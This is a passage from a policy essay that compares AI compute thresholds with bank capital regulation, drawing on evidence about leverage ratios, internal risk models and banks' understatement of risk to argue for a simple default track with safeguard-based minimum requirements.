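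Ord's rule of thumb for language models is that multiplying inference compute by ten is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. If a user runs a model trained with 10^24 FLOP at 10,000 times its usual inference compute, that is four tenfold increases, worth 2.8 in pre-training. The model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The research behind the rule gives a range of 0.5 to 1, so the equivalent could be between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP, but even the lowest figure reaches the American threshold.

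The rule has limits because extra inference compute helps most with tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and many methods stop improving beyond a certain amount. Ord adds that developers were quickly raising that amount. OpenAI's o3 could already use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

When Ord wrote, pre-training seemed to have stalled, and he thought inference might replace it as the main source of progress. OpenAI's pre-training loss has since fallen faster than before, so developers now seem to be improving both. A regulator can therefore still infer something about a model's starting point from its training compute, but much less about what a determined user can do with the model.

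Scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and the ability to work in steps, widens the gap. *Beyond Training* argues that an agent's capability depends as much on this software as on the model. The model's developer often doesn't write the scaffolding, so even an honest developer may not know how capable the finished system is.

### Will developers stop just short of a threshold?

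Banks shortened credit lines to 364 days to stay under a one-year regulatory threshold, since losing one day made almost no difference to anyone. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that compute thresholds likewise give developers another reason to use less compute.

The strength of that reason depends on how much compute a developer would have to cut. Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and cuts it to 9.9 × 10^25 to avoid the American state laws. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, that 10% cut sets the developer back just over a month and saves about $3 million in chips. A developer that plans 4 × 10^26 FLOP would be set back 16 months, which hardly any leading company would accept. Any bunching should therefore be close to the threshold, among companies that aren't competing for the lead.

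Whether models bunch just below a compute threshold also depends on the duties it triggers. In the three states, crossing the threshold alone mostly means publishing a short report and reporting incidents, and avoiding that is hardly worth a month's delay. The EU's duties are heavier, so bunching is more likely just below its threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

A regulator could check whether developers are keeping models just below a threshold by counting models in two bands of equal proportional width, such as 8 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP and 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^25. If developers ignored the threshold, the two counts should be similar. Twelve models in the lower band and three in the upper one would be suspicious. Outsiders can't easily do this, because developers seldom publish their compute. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models doesn't show whether they were just below 10^26 FLOP or far below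 it.

Reported figures could also bunch below the EU threshold without any change in training, because a developer slightly over it could use the Commission's 30% margin of error to report a lower figure. This is closer to what banks did with the definition of default, and the developer could do it without giving up any capability.

### What finer rules cost

#### More classes

Adding classes makes each jump in obligations smaller. Suppose the full duties cost $6 million and all begin at 10^26 FLOP. A developer slightly above the threshold saves $6 million by trimming its training run. If the duties instead come in three steps of $2 million, at 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 10^26, trimming saves only $2 million. But more models will be close to a threshold, and the regulator must justify and update three thresholds instead of one.

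Dividing compute into narrower classes does little to address differences in risk within each class. A harmful distilled model and a harmless model can use the same amount of compute, so no number of classes will separate them.

Merging classes, as Basel III did with credit lines, avoids extra boundaries but may leave others. According to Clifford Chance, banks will count 10% of the unused amount for lines they can cancel at any time and 40% for other lines. A cancellable line of €100 million therefore needs €0.8 million of capital instead of €3.2 million, which gives banks a reason to write more contracts as cancellable.

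#### Several criteria

A second measure can distinguish between models that a compute threshold treats alike. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute thresholds with capability evaluations or the number of users. They consider it misguided to argue about whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, because the two work together. Hooker recommends an index of several measures, with a cut-off that moves each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models.

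An index can leave out the models that most need attention. Suppose a regulator scores models out of 100 on four measures and covers any with an average of at least 50. The virus-designing model scores 95 for biology, 30 for compute, 20 for general ability and 5 for number of users. Its average is 37.5, so the rule doesn't cover it. Using the highest score instead of the average would cover this model, but also a harmless chatbot that scores 90 for its number of users.

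For distillation, also asking whether the developer trained the model on the outputs of a model above the threshold would probably do more than an index. New York's original bill had a rule of this kind. A company that distils its own model can answer easily, but the rule is harder to enforce when a developer has secretly collected the outputs of a competitor's model.

Inference compute is harder to add. Ord considers a second threshold, at perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose later training lets them benefit from a lot of inference, but warns that it would make the rule more complicated and less clear. Such training has since become common, so the second threshold might now cover almost every new language model above 10^24 FLOP.

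#### Designating individual models

Harned notes that using distillation to stay below the EU threshold may not work, because the AI Act also allows regulators to classify models by benchmarks and other indicators. The European Commission can also designate individual models, which suits rare exceptions because it can consider everything it knows about one model without changing the rule for the rest. However, the Commission has to find the model first, usually after release, and a developer can't be sure in advance whether its model will be designated. These drawbacks are acceptable for a handful of exceptions a year, but if there were hundreds, the Commission would in effect be assessing every model individually.

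Designation also applies to a model, but much of the extra risk from inference and scaffolding comes from how particular people use it. A regulator could put some duties on the companies that run models for customers. *Beyond Training* assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict use and finds that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. The ratings are mainly one researcher's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

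The same assessment found none of the 20 adequate against a government that runs a model itself and wants to evade control. The 20 also depend heavily on commercial providers. If a developer publishes the weights of a small biology model, a user can run it on their own computer and remove its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning. A regulator's last good chance to act on such a model is before the developer publishes the weights.

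## Simple rules and risk-sensitive models under deep uncertainty

Most remedies for coarse rules, such as extra criteria or individual designation, require the regulator to use more information about each model. But economists have found cases in banking and investment where rules that ignored most of the available information did better than rules that used more of it. Whether a compute threshold has the same advantage depends on why those rules worked.

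### Risk and deep uncertainty

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities or can estimate them from many similar cases, from uncertainty, where nobody knows them. A champagne factory faces risk, for example, because it can estimate the chance that a bottle will burst by counting how many do. Deep uncertainty is the extreme case, in which informed people can't agree on the probabilities or on how to settle the disagreement.

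Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, treat financial crises as cases of uncertainty rather than risk. Crises have few precedents, a small shock can fade or spread depending on which bank it hits, and people's beliefs about the economy change how it behaves.

A bank estimating how many of its 4,000 similar borrowers will default next year faces something close to risk, at least in an ordinary year. But if a developer estimates that its model has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, it faces deep uncertainty, because no available record could rule out a 1% chance.

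### Bias and variance

Statisticians explain the success of simple rules by splitting a method's error into parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far off the method is on average. Variance is how much its answers would vary if it had learned from different samples of data. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict.

Suppose a bank lends to two groups of companies whose true default rates, which nobody knows, are 1% and 2% a year. A simple rule assumes 1.5% for both groups. It is always wrong by half a percentage point, so its squared error is 0.25, but it has no variance because it uses no data. A model estimates each group's rate from the defaults the bank has seen. It is right on average, but with only 100 borrowers in a group, one extra default raises the estimate by one percentage point.

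| Borrowers observed in each group | Squared error of the 1.5% rule | Average squared error of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.48 |
| 590 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The rule has a lower average squared error than the model until each group has about 590 borrowers. Real defaults cluster in recessions, so a real model would need more data than this to overtake the rule. But the rule's advantage also depends on the regulator's assumption being roughly right. If the regulator had assumed 3% for everyone, the rule's average squared error would be 2.5, and the model would overtake it with about 60 borrowers in each group.

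A model's variance grows with the number of parameters it has to estimate. In *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech by two Bank of England officials, Haldane and Madouros (2012) guessed that a large bank's loan models contain thousands of estimated or calibrated parameters, perhaps tens of thousands. A typical credit model draws on 20 to 30 years of data, which covers barely one cycle of boom and crisis.

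Even the right kind of model may predict worse than a simpler one when data is limited. Haldane and Madouros generated artificial share prices from a known formula, then tried to predict how much they would fluctuate. With less than about two years of data, a simpler formula predicted better than the true one, because the true one had more numbers to estimate. The true formula needed more than 400 years of data to beat another, much simpler formula.

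### Dividing money equally

The best-known test of this idea comes from investment. An investor who knew the average return of every asset, how much each return varies and how the returns move together could calculate the best possible portfolio, but real investors have to estimate them from past prices. A simpler approach is to put an equal share of the money, 1/N, into each of N assets.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared splitting money equally among assets with 14 optimising methods on seven sets of market data. When each method was tested on data not used to fit it, none was consistently better than equal division. Using figures typical of US shares, they calculated that the basic optimising method would need about 3,000 months of data to outperform equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Investors typically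 use 60 or 120 months.

A 2006 draft of DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal's *1/N* shows how a small estimation error can greatly distort a portfolio. In its example, two assets both return 8% a year on average, vary equally and move almost exactly together, so the best portfolio is half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9% instead of 8%, the formula gives a portfolio with 635% of the money in the first asset and −535% in the second. An investor with €100 would have to borrow and sell €535 of the second asset to buy €635 of the first.

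DeMiguel and colleagues used equal division as a benchmark and did not recommend it. They expected optimising to outperform it when the data history is long, when the best portfolio is much better than the equal one, and when there are few assets.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the test with data up to 2023. Again no method did best on every dataset, though more methods than before beat equal division on some of them. On one set of 24 US share portfolios, the basic optimising method had a return per unit of risk of 0.42, against 0.19 for equal division. On a set of industry portfolios, it had 0.06 against 0.22. The optimiser can be worth using, but an investor would have to know in advance which kind of market they were in.

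### Which banks failed in 2007–09

The equivalent of equal division in bank regulation is the leverage ratio:

leverage ratio = capital ÷ total assets

The leverage ratio gives every asset the same weight, whatever its risk. A bank with €40 million of capital and €1,000 million of assets has a leverage ratio of 4%. If its average risk weight is 25%, it has €250 million of risk-weighted assets, so its risk-weighted ratio is a healthy-looking 16%.

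Haldane and Madouros tested whether risk-weighted capital ratios or leverage ratios would have given better warning of the financial crisis. They studied about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006, 37 of which later failed or needed government intervention. Those 37 had significantly lower leverage ratios than the other banks, by 1.2 percentage points on average, but their risk-weighted ratios weren't significantly different. A minimum leverage ratio of about 4%, compared with the Basel minimum of 3%, would have struck the best balance between missed failures and false alarms. Guarding against failure would have required more than 7%.

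The result reversed in a second sample of 8,500 US banks, most of them small, of which 442 failed. There the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. One explanation is that small banks are simple enough for risk weights to work. Another is that US banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, so the weaker ones may have taken risks the ratio doesn't measure.

A further test on the same banks makes the first explanation less convincing, because even small banks weren't simple enough for the more complex method to easily do better. Haldane and Madouros tried to predict failures with a model that combined five standard indicators of a bank's health. When the model learned from only 100 banks, each indicator did better alone than all five together. With 1,000 banks, the combined model still did worse than a single measure of how much cash and similar assets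 a bank held.

Aikman and colleagues extended the sample of large banks to 116, of which 42 failed, and looked for the best cut-off for each of 11 indicators. Flagging every bank with a leverage ratio below 4.15% would have caught 74% of the failures and wrongly flagged 35% of the survivors, a gap of 39 percentage points. The best cut-off for the risk-weighted ratio had a gap of only about 22 points. UBS was below the leverage cut-off, with a ratio of 1.7% at the end of 2006, and later needed support from the Swiss authorities.

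This evidence doesn't test banks' own models, although it is often used against them. Aikman and colleagues point out that banks still reported their 2006 ratios under Basel I, which used a handful of fixed weights. The comparison was therefore between a very simple rule and an even simpler one, and it can't be used to judge how the internal ratings-based approach (IRB) would have done.

### Fixed weights against banks' estimates

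Aikman and colleagues tested banks' own estimates with a simulation. They took the default rates of rated companies from 1920 to 2011, shuffled them in ten-year blocks to create 100 artificial histories, and gave an imaginary bank a loan portfolio like those of the big UK banks. They then calculated the bank's capital under Basel I, under the standard weights of Basel II, and under IRB with default probabilities estimated from the previous five years. The IRB formula is designed so that losses should exceed capital in only 0.1% of years.

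| Share of years in which losses exceeded capital | IRB | Basel I | Basel II standard weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole portfolio | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Loans rated B | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Loans rated CCC or lower | 6.4% | 30% | 18.7% |

For the whole portfolio, IRB failed ten times as often as it was supposed to. After a few calm years, the bad years dropped out of the five-year data window, the estimates fell, and the bank had too little capital when defaults returned. IRB required only two-thirds as much capital on average as the fixed Basel II weights, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because the fixed weights still did better when scaled down to the same average.

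The own-estimate approach (IRB) clearly performed better on the riskiest loans. Companies rated CCC or lower default often, so even five years of data contain plenty of information, and a fixed 8% capital requirement is far too low. IRB set a requirement two to three times as high, which these loans needed.

Two changes made IRB more reliable. The first was using about 20 years of data instead of five, which allowed a typical portfolio to meet the 0.1% target. The second was setting a minimum default probability of half the historical average. With that minimum, losses on loans rated AA to B never exceeded capital, and the bank generally needed less capital than under the standard weights. The simulation makes IRB look better than it is because it doesn't include banks choosing estimates to lower their requirements.

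Simple methods did not always perform best in the study. Aikman and colleagues built a decision tree with up to four yes-or-no questions about a bank, starting with its leverage ratio. It correctly flagged 82% of the banks that failed, but also flagged half of those that survived. It missed the American bank Wachovia, which looked sound on the tree's measures but had lent heavily to risky home buyers. When the researchers tested trees on banks they hadn't used to build them, an ordinary statistical model did about as well, with slightly better or worse results depending on the indicators included.

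### When the simple measure becomes a target

A measure that predicts well may stop doing so once a rule depends on it, because people then have a reason to influence it. Most large banks outside the United States had no minimum leverage ratio before the crisis, so they had no reason to make theirs look good. The leverage ratio was a weaker predictor among the large US banks in Aikman and colleagues' sample, which did have a minimum. Some of the ratio's predictive success may therefore have depended on banks not yet having to meet a minimum.

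The obvious response to a leverage rule is to buy riskier assets. Suppose a bank has €1,000 million of assets and €250 million of risk-weighted assets. Ignoring differences in which capital counts, a 3% leverage ratio requires €30 million of capital, while the 8% risk-weighted rule requires €20 million. The bank can replace safe bonds with risky loans until its risk-weighted assets reach €375 million without needing more capital. Beyond that point, the risk-weighted rule requires more capital than the leverage ratio.

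European banks did take some extra risk. *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang, 2017) compared EU banks below the planned 3% minimum with those above it, before and after the Basel Committee announced the rule at the end of 2009. The banks below the minimum increased their risk-weighted assets by an extra 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points of total assets. In the example above, that would be €15 million to €25 million, far less than the €125 million available. These banks also raised their capital, and the study estimates that the extra capital would have outweighed even an increase in risk three times as large.

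*Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Choi, Holcomb and Morgan, 2018) found a clearer response in the United States, where a new leverage rule applied to the 15 largest banks but not to the next 18. After regulators settled the rule's details in 2014, the average yield on the covered banks' securities rose by about 0.4 percentage points relative to the others. The covered banks were buying riskier securities, not just selling safe ones, but their loans didn't become noticeably riskier. The banks most constrained by the rule raised more capital, so their overall risk didn't clearly increase, but Choi and colleagues found no sign that it fell.

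In Britain, by contrast, a study summarised in Finadium's *Bank of England working paper* found that banks subject to a leverage rule did not take on riskier assets, and that the cost of insuring their debt against default fell relative to that of other banks. Together, these studies suggest that banks shift modestly towards risk under a leverage rule. A risk-weighted requirement also applied in all three places and limited how far banks could shift, so none of the studies shows what banks would do under a leverage ratio alone.

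### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

Simple rules did well in these studies where data were scarce and extreme losses were rare but large. Both conditions seem even more likely to hold for frontier AI, but the studies don't all favour a compute threshold.

Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes, so an elaborate model has no data from which to estimate their probability. The same lack of data makes it hard to choose the threshold for a simple rule. Because 37 large banks had failed, Haldane and Madouros could calculate that a 4% leverage ratio would have worked best. Nobody can do the same for 10^26 FLOP, and a badly chosen number can remove a simple rule's advantage, as the 3% default rate did in the lending example. Forecasts of capability don't have this problem, because a regulator can soon check them against test results.

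AI also changes quickly. In the bank simulation, 20 years of data made the IRB estimates usable, but an AI developer can't wait 20 years, and data that old would describe models nobody uses. A simple rule avoids this problem only if its number stays valid. Equal division has no number that could go out of date, and a 3% leverage ratio means much the same today as it did ten years ago. But developers get more capability from 10^26 FLOP every year. Rapid change is therefore as good a reason to distrust a compute threshold that nobody updates as it is to distrust complicated risk models.

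The case for simple rules is stronger when harms are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events cause most of the damage. Imagine a technology that causes $1 million of damage in a normal year and $1 billion in one year out of 200. The true average is about $6 million a year. But there is about a 90% chance that 20 years of records contain no extreme year, and an average taken from those records would then be only $1 million. Aikman and colleagues found that model-based capital requirements did worse as extreme outcomes became more common in their simulated data. A default that stays in force through quiet years avoids this error. This is a strong reason not to let developers drop safeguards merely because nothing has gone wrong yet.

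The comparison is weakest on adaptation, because developers and attackers can change their behavior to get around a rule. The dog in Haldane and Madouros's title catches a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze stays constant, without calculating the flight path. This works partly because the frisbee's path doesn't depend on what the dog does. Similarly, one investor's decision to split money equally across assets doesn't make markets move against that strategy. But developers can distil a large model into a small one that is below the threshold, and attackers can buy more inference compute for a model that no rule covers. Making the rule more complex wouldn't solve this, because it would give them more numbers to manipulate. The bank studies suggest adding a second simple measure that catches what the first one misses. For example, a developer that keeps its compute low but gains capability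 would still have to pass a capability test.

### A buffer and an input

A compute threshold is as easy to state as a leverage ratio, but only the leverage ratio measures protection against losses. If a bank's capital is 8% of its assets, it can lose 7% of those assets and still repay its depositors, whether the losses come from mortgages, shares or something no supervisor had thought of. The rule is useful under deep uncertainty because the regulator doesn't need to know what will go wrong.

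Training compute is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is, and it doesn't measure how well the model is protected against misuse. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is no better protected than one trained with 1.1 × 10^26, but a threshold of 10^26 would require only the second model's developer to provide protection.

Compute is more like a bank's size than its capital, but measures linked to size can still help predict failure. In Aikman and colleagues' study, one of the best predictors, about as good as the leverage ratio, was the dollar amount a bank had borrowed from markets and other large lenders, which tends to be higher at bigger banks. A crude measure of scale can therefore work as a first filter, which only needs to identify where trouble is more likely.

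The closest thing to a capital buffer in AI would be safeguards that limit damage whatever its cause, such as the ability to shut down every copy of a model quickly, secure storage of its weights, and restrictions on what it can reach on a network. Regulators could test some of these directly, for instance by timing a shutdown drill. But nobody has a way to combine them into one ratio, and most stop working once a developer publishes the weights.

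### A default, a floor or both

Haldane and Madouros argued for replacing banks' own models in the capital rules with broad standard weights, and for giving the leverage ratio equal standing with the risk-weighted capital ratio. Later evidence supports the equal standing more than it supports removing the models. In Aikman and colleagues' simulation, model estimates with a minimum needed less capital than the standard weights and were just as safe for most loans. The standard weights were badly wrong for the riskiest loans. A leverage ratio alone would leave banks free to shift heavily into risky assets.

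For AI, this supports having both tracks, with limits on what a developer's own assessment can change. A simple default should apply while evidence is limited, and compute is good enough for deciding which developers start under it if the regulator keeps the threshold up to date. A developer could then earn relief from the default through its record of forecasting capabilities, but not through its estimates of catastrophic risk.

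Developers should also face minimum requirements that no assessment can lower. These requirements have to protect people when an assessment is wrong, so they should be based on safeguards rather than compute. A regulator could reasonably let a developer with a good forecasting record in biology skip some biology tests, but the developer would still have to secure the model's weights and be able to shut the model down.

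## The incentive to leave the default track

A developer that earns permission to skip some tests saves money and gets its model to customers sooner. Without that saving, few developers would build a forecasting record and show it to a regulator. But the saving also rewards developers for making their assessments come out low. Banks have worked under this mixed incentive since Basel II took effect in 2007, and economists have studied the results loan by loan.

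### What permission is worth to a bank

Relief is the capital a firm saves, or the obligations it avoids, by moving from the default track to its own assessment. A bank that lends €100 million to an unrated company must hold €8 million of capital at the standard weight. If the bank's own estimates produce a weight of 60%, it must hold €4.8 million, so the relief is €3.2 million.

The bank can now fund that €3.2 million of the loan with debt, which is cheaper than shareholders' money. If shareholders expect a return eight percentage points higher than the interest on the debt, the bank saves about €256,000 a year. It could also use the freed capital to back another €67 million of loans with the same 60% weight.

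Regulators intended some of this incentive. A bank has to pay for data, software and specialist staff before a supervisor will approve its models. The Basel Committee wanted large banks to make that investment, so it set the average capital requirement lower under the internal ratings-based approach (IRB) than under the standardised approach, as *Leverage Ratio Requirement and Credit Allocation under Basel III* (Kiema and Jokivuolle, 2010) points out.

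Before Basel II took effect, regulators asked banks in 31 countries to calculate how much capital they would save. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Results of the fifth quantitative impact study (QIS 5)* (2006) compares banks that calculated their requirements under more than one approach. For large banks in the G10 countries, foundation IRB required 13.3% less capital than the standardised approach, and advanced IRB required 5.1% less than foundation IRB. The two figures come from different banks, but together they suggest that a bank moving from the standardised approach to advanced IRB would save about 18%, or €1.4 million on a requirement of €8 million.

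About a third of the G10 banks in the comparison would have saved no capital by moving to foundation IRB. Yet none of the 82 large G10 banks planned to stay on the standardised approach, so saving capital can't have been their only motive. Supervisors also expected large banks to use IRB, as Kiema and Jokivuolle mention.

The American exercise showed bigger savings. In the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS's *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006), total requirements for 26 institutions were 15.5% lower than under the existing rules, and requirements fell by more than 26% at half the institutions. The falls would have been smaller in practice, because the study left out a 6% increase that the Basel Committee had added to IRB credit requirements and took place in 2004, when few borrowers were defaulting. The regulators estimated that requirements for some types of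 loan could rise or fall by 20% or more over an economic cycle.

The regulators also asked some of the banks to assess the same large loans, which several banks had funded jointly. The capital requirements varied widely, and some banks' figures were consistently lower than others'. No bank's actual capital depended on its answers, so much of this disagreement was probably honest. The regulators attributed it mainly to differences in data and methods, some of which Basel II explicitly allowed. Two banks can therefore disagree about a borrower without either gaming the rules, which matters for interpreting the later studies.

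The results worried American regulators. In September 2005 they postponed Basel II and added temporary limits on how far a bank's requirement could fall. The FDIC (2005) attributes this decision largely to the study.

### German loans on both tracks

Germany's introduction of Basel II was close to an experiment. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied 1,603 German banks, 45 of which applied to use IRB. Supervisors approved those banks' models one portfolio at a time, which took up to five years. Meanwhile, each of the 45 banks reported default probabilities for all its company loans, but these affected its capital only in portfolios the supervisor had already approved. Behn and colleagues could therefore compare estimates that saved the bank money with estimates that didn't.

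From 2008 to 2012, the average estimated probability of default was 1.8% for internal ratings-based (IRB) loans and 2.6% for loans still on standard weights. But the IRB loans defaulted slightly more often, at 2.1% to 3.0% a year, against 1.9% to 2.6% for the others. On average, the banks underestimated defaults only for the IRB loans, where a lower estimate reduced their capital requirement.

The two sets of loans went to different companies, which might explain part of the gap. To rule this out, the study looked at companies that had borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, with one loan under IRB and the other on standard weights. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year, but the estimate from the IRB portfolio was 22% to 29% lower. Correcting that gap would raise the capital requirement for a typical unsecured loan of €100 million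 from €5.2 million to about €6 million.

The understatement was worst for the companies that looked safest:

| Bank's estimated probability of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 million, from the estimates | Capital per €100 million, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.9 million | €6.1 million |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.9 million | €7.8 million |
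| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.7 million | €9.4 million |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.5 million | €14.3 million |

This pattern fits the incentives. In the IRB formula, required capital rises steeply with the probability of default when that probability is low and more slowly when it is high, so a small reduction in a low estimate lowers required capital the most. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, if the formula had used actual default rates. About €24 billion of that was for the loans in the top row.

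Regulators seem to have intended only a small part of the relief. The loans on standard weights had an average risk weight of 61.6%, because collateral reduced many of the weights below 100%. Putting the banks' own estimates for those same loans through the IRB formula would have given 59.0%, so the formula itself would have saved only 2.6 percentage points. The average weight on the IRB loans was 49.0%. These were different loans but no safer, so most of the difference seems to have come from low estimates.

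#### Did the banks know?

Banks charged average interest of 8.8% on IRB loans and 7.9% on the others, which suggests that they priced in risk that their reported estimates left out. The researchers had to work out these rates from repayment records, which they could do for only a small part of the sample. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain from capital relief, also reported lower probabilities of default than better-capitalised banks did for the same company in the same year.

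Other findings don't look like deliberate falsification. When a portfolio moved to IRB, the default estimates for existing borrowers didn't drop, but the estimates for new loans were too low. By 2009, banks had underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more on IRB loans from the year after the reform than on those from the year before. The approved models were also slightly better than the unapproved ones at predicting which companies would default, even though their estimates were too low overall.

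An honest bank could end up with low estimates through a "winner's curse". If three banks estimate a company's probability of default at 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.7%, the first needs the least capital, offers the best terms and makes the loan, so the credit register records only the lowest estimate. Over thousands of such loans, the recorded estimates will be too low. But a bank that won business through optimistic estimates should have charged less for its IRB loans, and on average these banks charged more.

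Behn and colleagues think the banks "optimised" their requirements within the discretion they had, and say their paper isn't about outright fraud. Comparing two banks' estimates for the same company gives strong evidence that the capital rule affected those estimates, but it can't show whether a manager ordered lower numbers or loan officers stopped recording bad news that would have raised the estimates.

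### Banks before and after approval

Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, studied whole banks instead of individual loans. They tracked risk-weighted assets as a share of total assets at 115 banks in 21 OECD countries. All the banks eventually received permission to use IRB.

The share fell after approval. The bank might have moved into safer assets, measured the same risks more accurately, made mistakes in its models or manipulated them. Mariathasan and Merrouche still found a fall after adjusting for the kinds of assets each bank held, and they argue that better measurement and modelling choices can't account for all of it. The fall was largest at banks with little capital, as they would expect if banks were manipulating their weights.

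Approval also seems to have made risk weights less informative. In the column *Capital adequacy and hidden risk*, Mariathasan and Merrouche compare banks that failed and went through resolution in 2007–10 with banks that survived. The two groups' risk-weighted figures were much harder to tell apart after the move to IRB than before. If the new models had only measured risk more accurately, the groups should have become easier to tell apart.

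This study covers many more countries than the German one, but it is weaker evidence of intent. It uses totals for each bank, so it can't show that a bank understated the risk of any particular loan. A bank that shifted towards safer borrowers within the same asset class would look much like one that manipulated its models.

### Several banks, one borrower

A large company often borrows from a syndicate, a group of banks that each fund part of the same loan. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compares American banks' risk estimates for identical syndicated loans. The banks with less capital reported lower risk. In an earlier version of the study, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, the gap in estimated probability of default reached one percentage point across a bank's portfolio. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained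 less of the loans' prices than high-capital banks' estimates did, which suggests they contained less information.

Plosser and Santos found that the same bank tended to report lower risk when its own capital was lower. The relationship remained after they adjusted for each bank's usual level of optimism, which could lead a bank both to report lower risk and to see less need for capital.

Constant optimism therefore can't explain the result. But a bank under financial strain may cut its risk staff or update its models late, and either would make its estimates worse without anyone intending to mislead. The researchers conclude that banks underreport risk in response to capital requirements. That seems the most likely explanation, since the German interest rates also support it.

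Other studies of syndicated loans suggest a larger role for honest disagreement. Researchers at the Federal Reserve found that nine banks differed substantially in their default estimates for the same loans, but that only a few were consistently above or below the median bank. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, traces disagreement about a borrower partly to the banks' models and private information, and partly to their incentives. Together, the evidence suggests that relief lowers estimates on average, but a low estimate from one bank proves very little about that bank.

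### Which loans end up on which track

Even honest estimates can cause trouble when there are two tracks. Suppose two companies each want to borrow €100 million. One has a modelled risk weight of 40% and the other has a modelled weight of 150%, while the standard weight for both is 100%.

| Borrower | Capital at an IRB bank | Capital at a standardised bank |
|---|---|---|
| Safer company | €3.2 million | €8 million |
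| Riskier company | €12 million | €8 million |

If banks pass their capital costs on to customers, the IRB bank will offer the safer company a better price, and the standardised bank will offer the riskier company a better price. Each company then borrows where its loan requires less capital, so the two loans together require €11.2 million, compared with €15.2 million if both companies borrowed from IRB banks and €16 million if both borrowed from standardised banks. The two-track system therefore requires less capital than either track alone would, even though no one has misstated a risk.

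Rafael Repullo and Javier Suarez set out this sorting in a 2004 model of loan pricing, which Kiema and Jokivuolle build on. Basel requires an IRB bank to eventually move all its portfolios to the IRB approach. This stops the bank from choosing the cheaper track for each loan, but it doesn't prevent the sorting, because borrowers can still choose between banks.

Hendrik Hakenes and Isabel Schnabel also considered bank size. An IRB system has large fixed costs, so big banks adopt it and small ones don't. The big banks can then undercut the small ones on safe loans, and competition pushes the small banks towards riskier customers. This is troubling because small banks also tend to have the simplest risk management.

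Matteo Benetton and co-authors tested the idea on about seven million UK mortgages from 2005 to 2015. They found that the gap between the two approaches caused lenders to specialise and concentrated high-risk mortgages at lenders with less sophisticated risk management. Unlike the studies of default estimates, this evidence has no bearing on lenders' intent, because the same pattern would have emerged even if every lender had reported its risks accurately.

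The German data show part of the same process. After the reform, the 45 IRB banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others, and the increase was greatest for companies with low estimated probabilities of default. Regulators wanted IRB to steer banks towards safe borrowers, but the banks had understated risk most for the companies with low estimates, so the additional lending was less safe than it looked.

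### When honesty pays

Supervisors can't see a borrower's true probability of default, so they have to make honest reporting worthwhile. Blum (2007), in *Why 'Basel II' May Need a Leverage Ratio Restriction*, models a bank that knows its own risk and a supervisor that can only sometimes catch or punish a false report. In simplified form, the bank will report honestly if

relief from understating ≤ chance of detection × penalty

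Suppose an honest estimate would have given a weight of 100% for the bank that saves €256,000 a year by reporting 60%. If the supervisor has a 10% chance each year of discovering the underreporting, the penalty must be at least €2.56 million to offset the saving. If the chance were 50%, a penalty of €512,000 would be enough.

Underestimates of risk are hard to detect because defaults are rare. In the safest group of German borrowers, banks estimated a default probability of about 0.06%, and the actual rate was about 0.53%. A supervisor checking a model that covered 100 such borrowers would see no defaults in about 59% of years, even though the estimate was nine times too low. Behn and colleagues could detect the underestimates because they pooled loans from many banks and models. Supervisors assessed one model at a time and had no data on the interest rates that revealed the problem.

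Penalties have a limit too, because a bank can't pay more than it has. If the bank in the example has only €2 million left after paying its debts, a penalty of €2.56 million is no worse for its shareholders than one of €2 million, and understating the risk becomes worthwhile. Supervisors often discover a false estimate through heavy losses, which may already have used up the capital needed to pay the fine.

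Blum proposes adding a leverage ratio, which requires some capital whatever risk the bank reports. Shareholders then have more of their own money to lose if the bank fails, which makes gambling less attractive. A bank with more capital can also pay a larger penalty. The crude rule therefore gives banks more reason to report honestly under the more detailed one. This argument for the leverage ratio is separate from its record of predicting failures.

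Colliard (2019), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, considers a supervisor that must pay to audit banks' models. The supervisor's best policy is to make capital requirements less sensitive to reported risk than they would be if audits were free. A bank then gains less from a biased model, so the supervisor needs fewer audits to discourage one. In terms of the inequality, the supervisor can reduce the relief when raising the chance of detection is too expensive.

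### What a developer would save

No AI law yet lets a developer earn lighter duties by having a regulator approve its assessment method. Nobody has data on how developers would respond to that option, so any prediction has to be inferred from banking.

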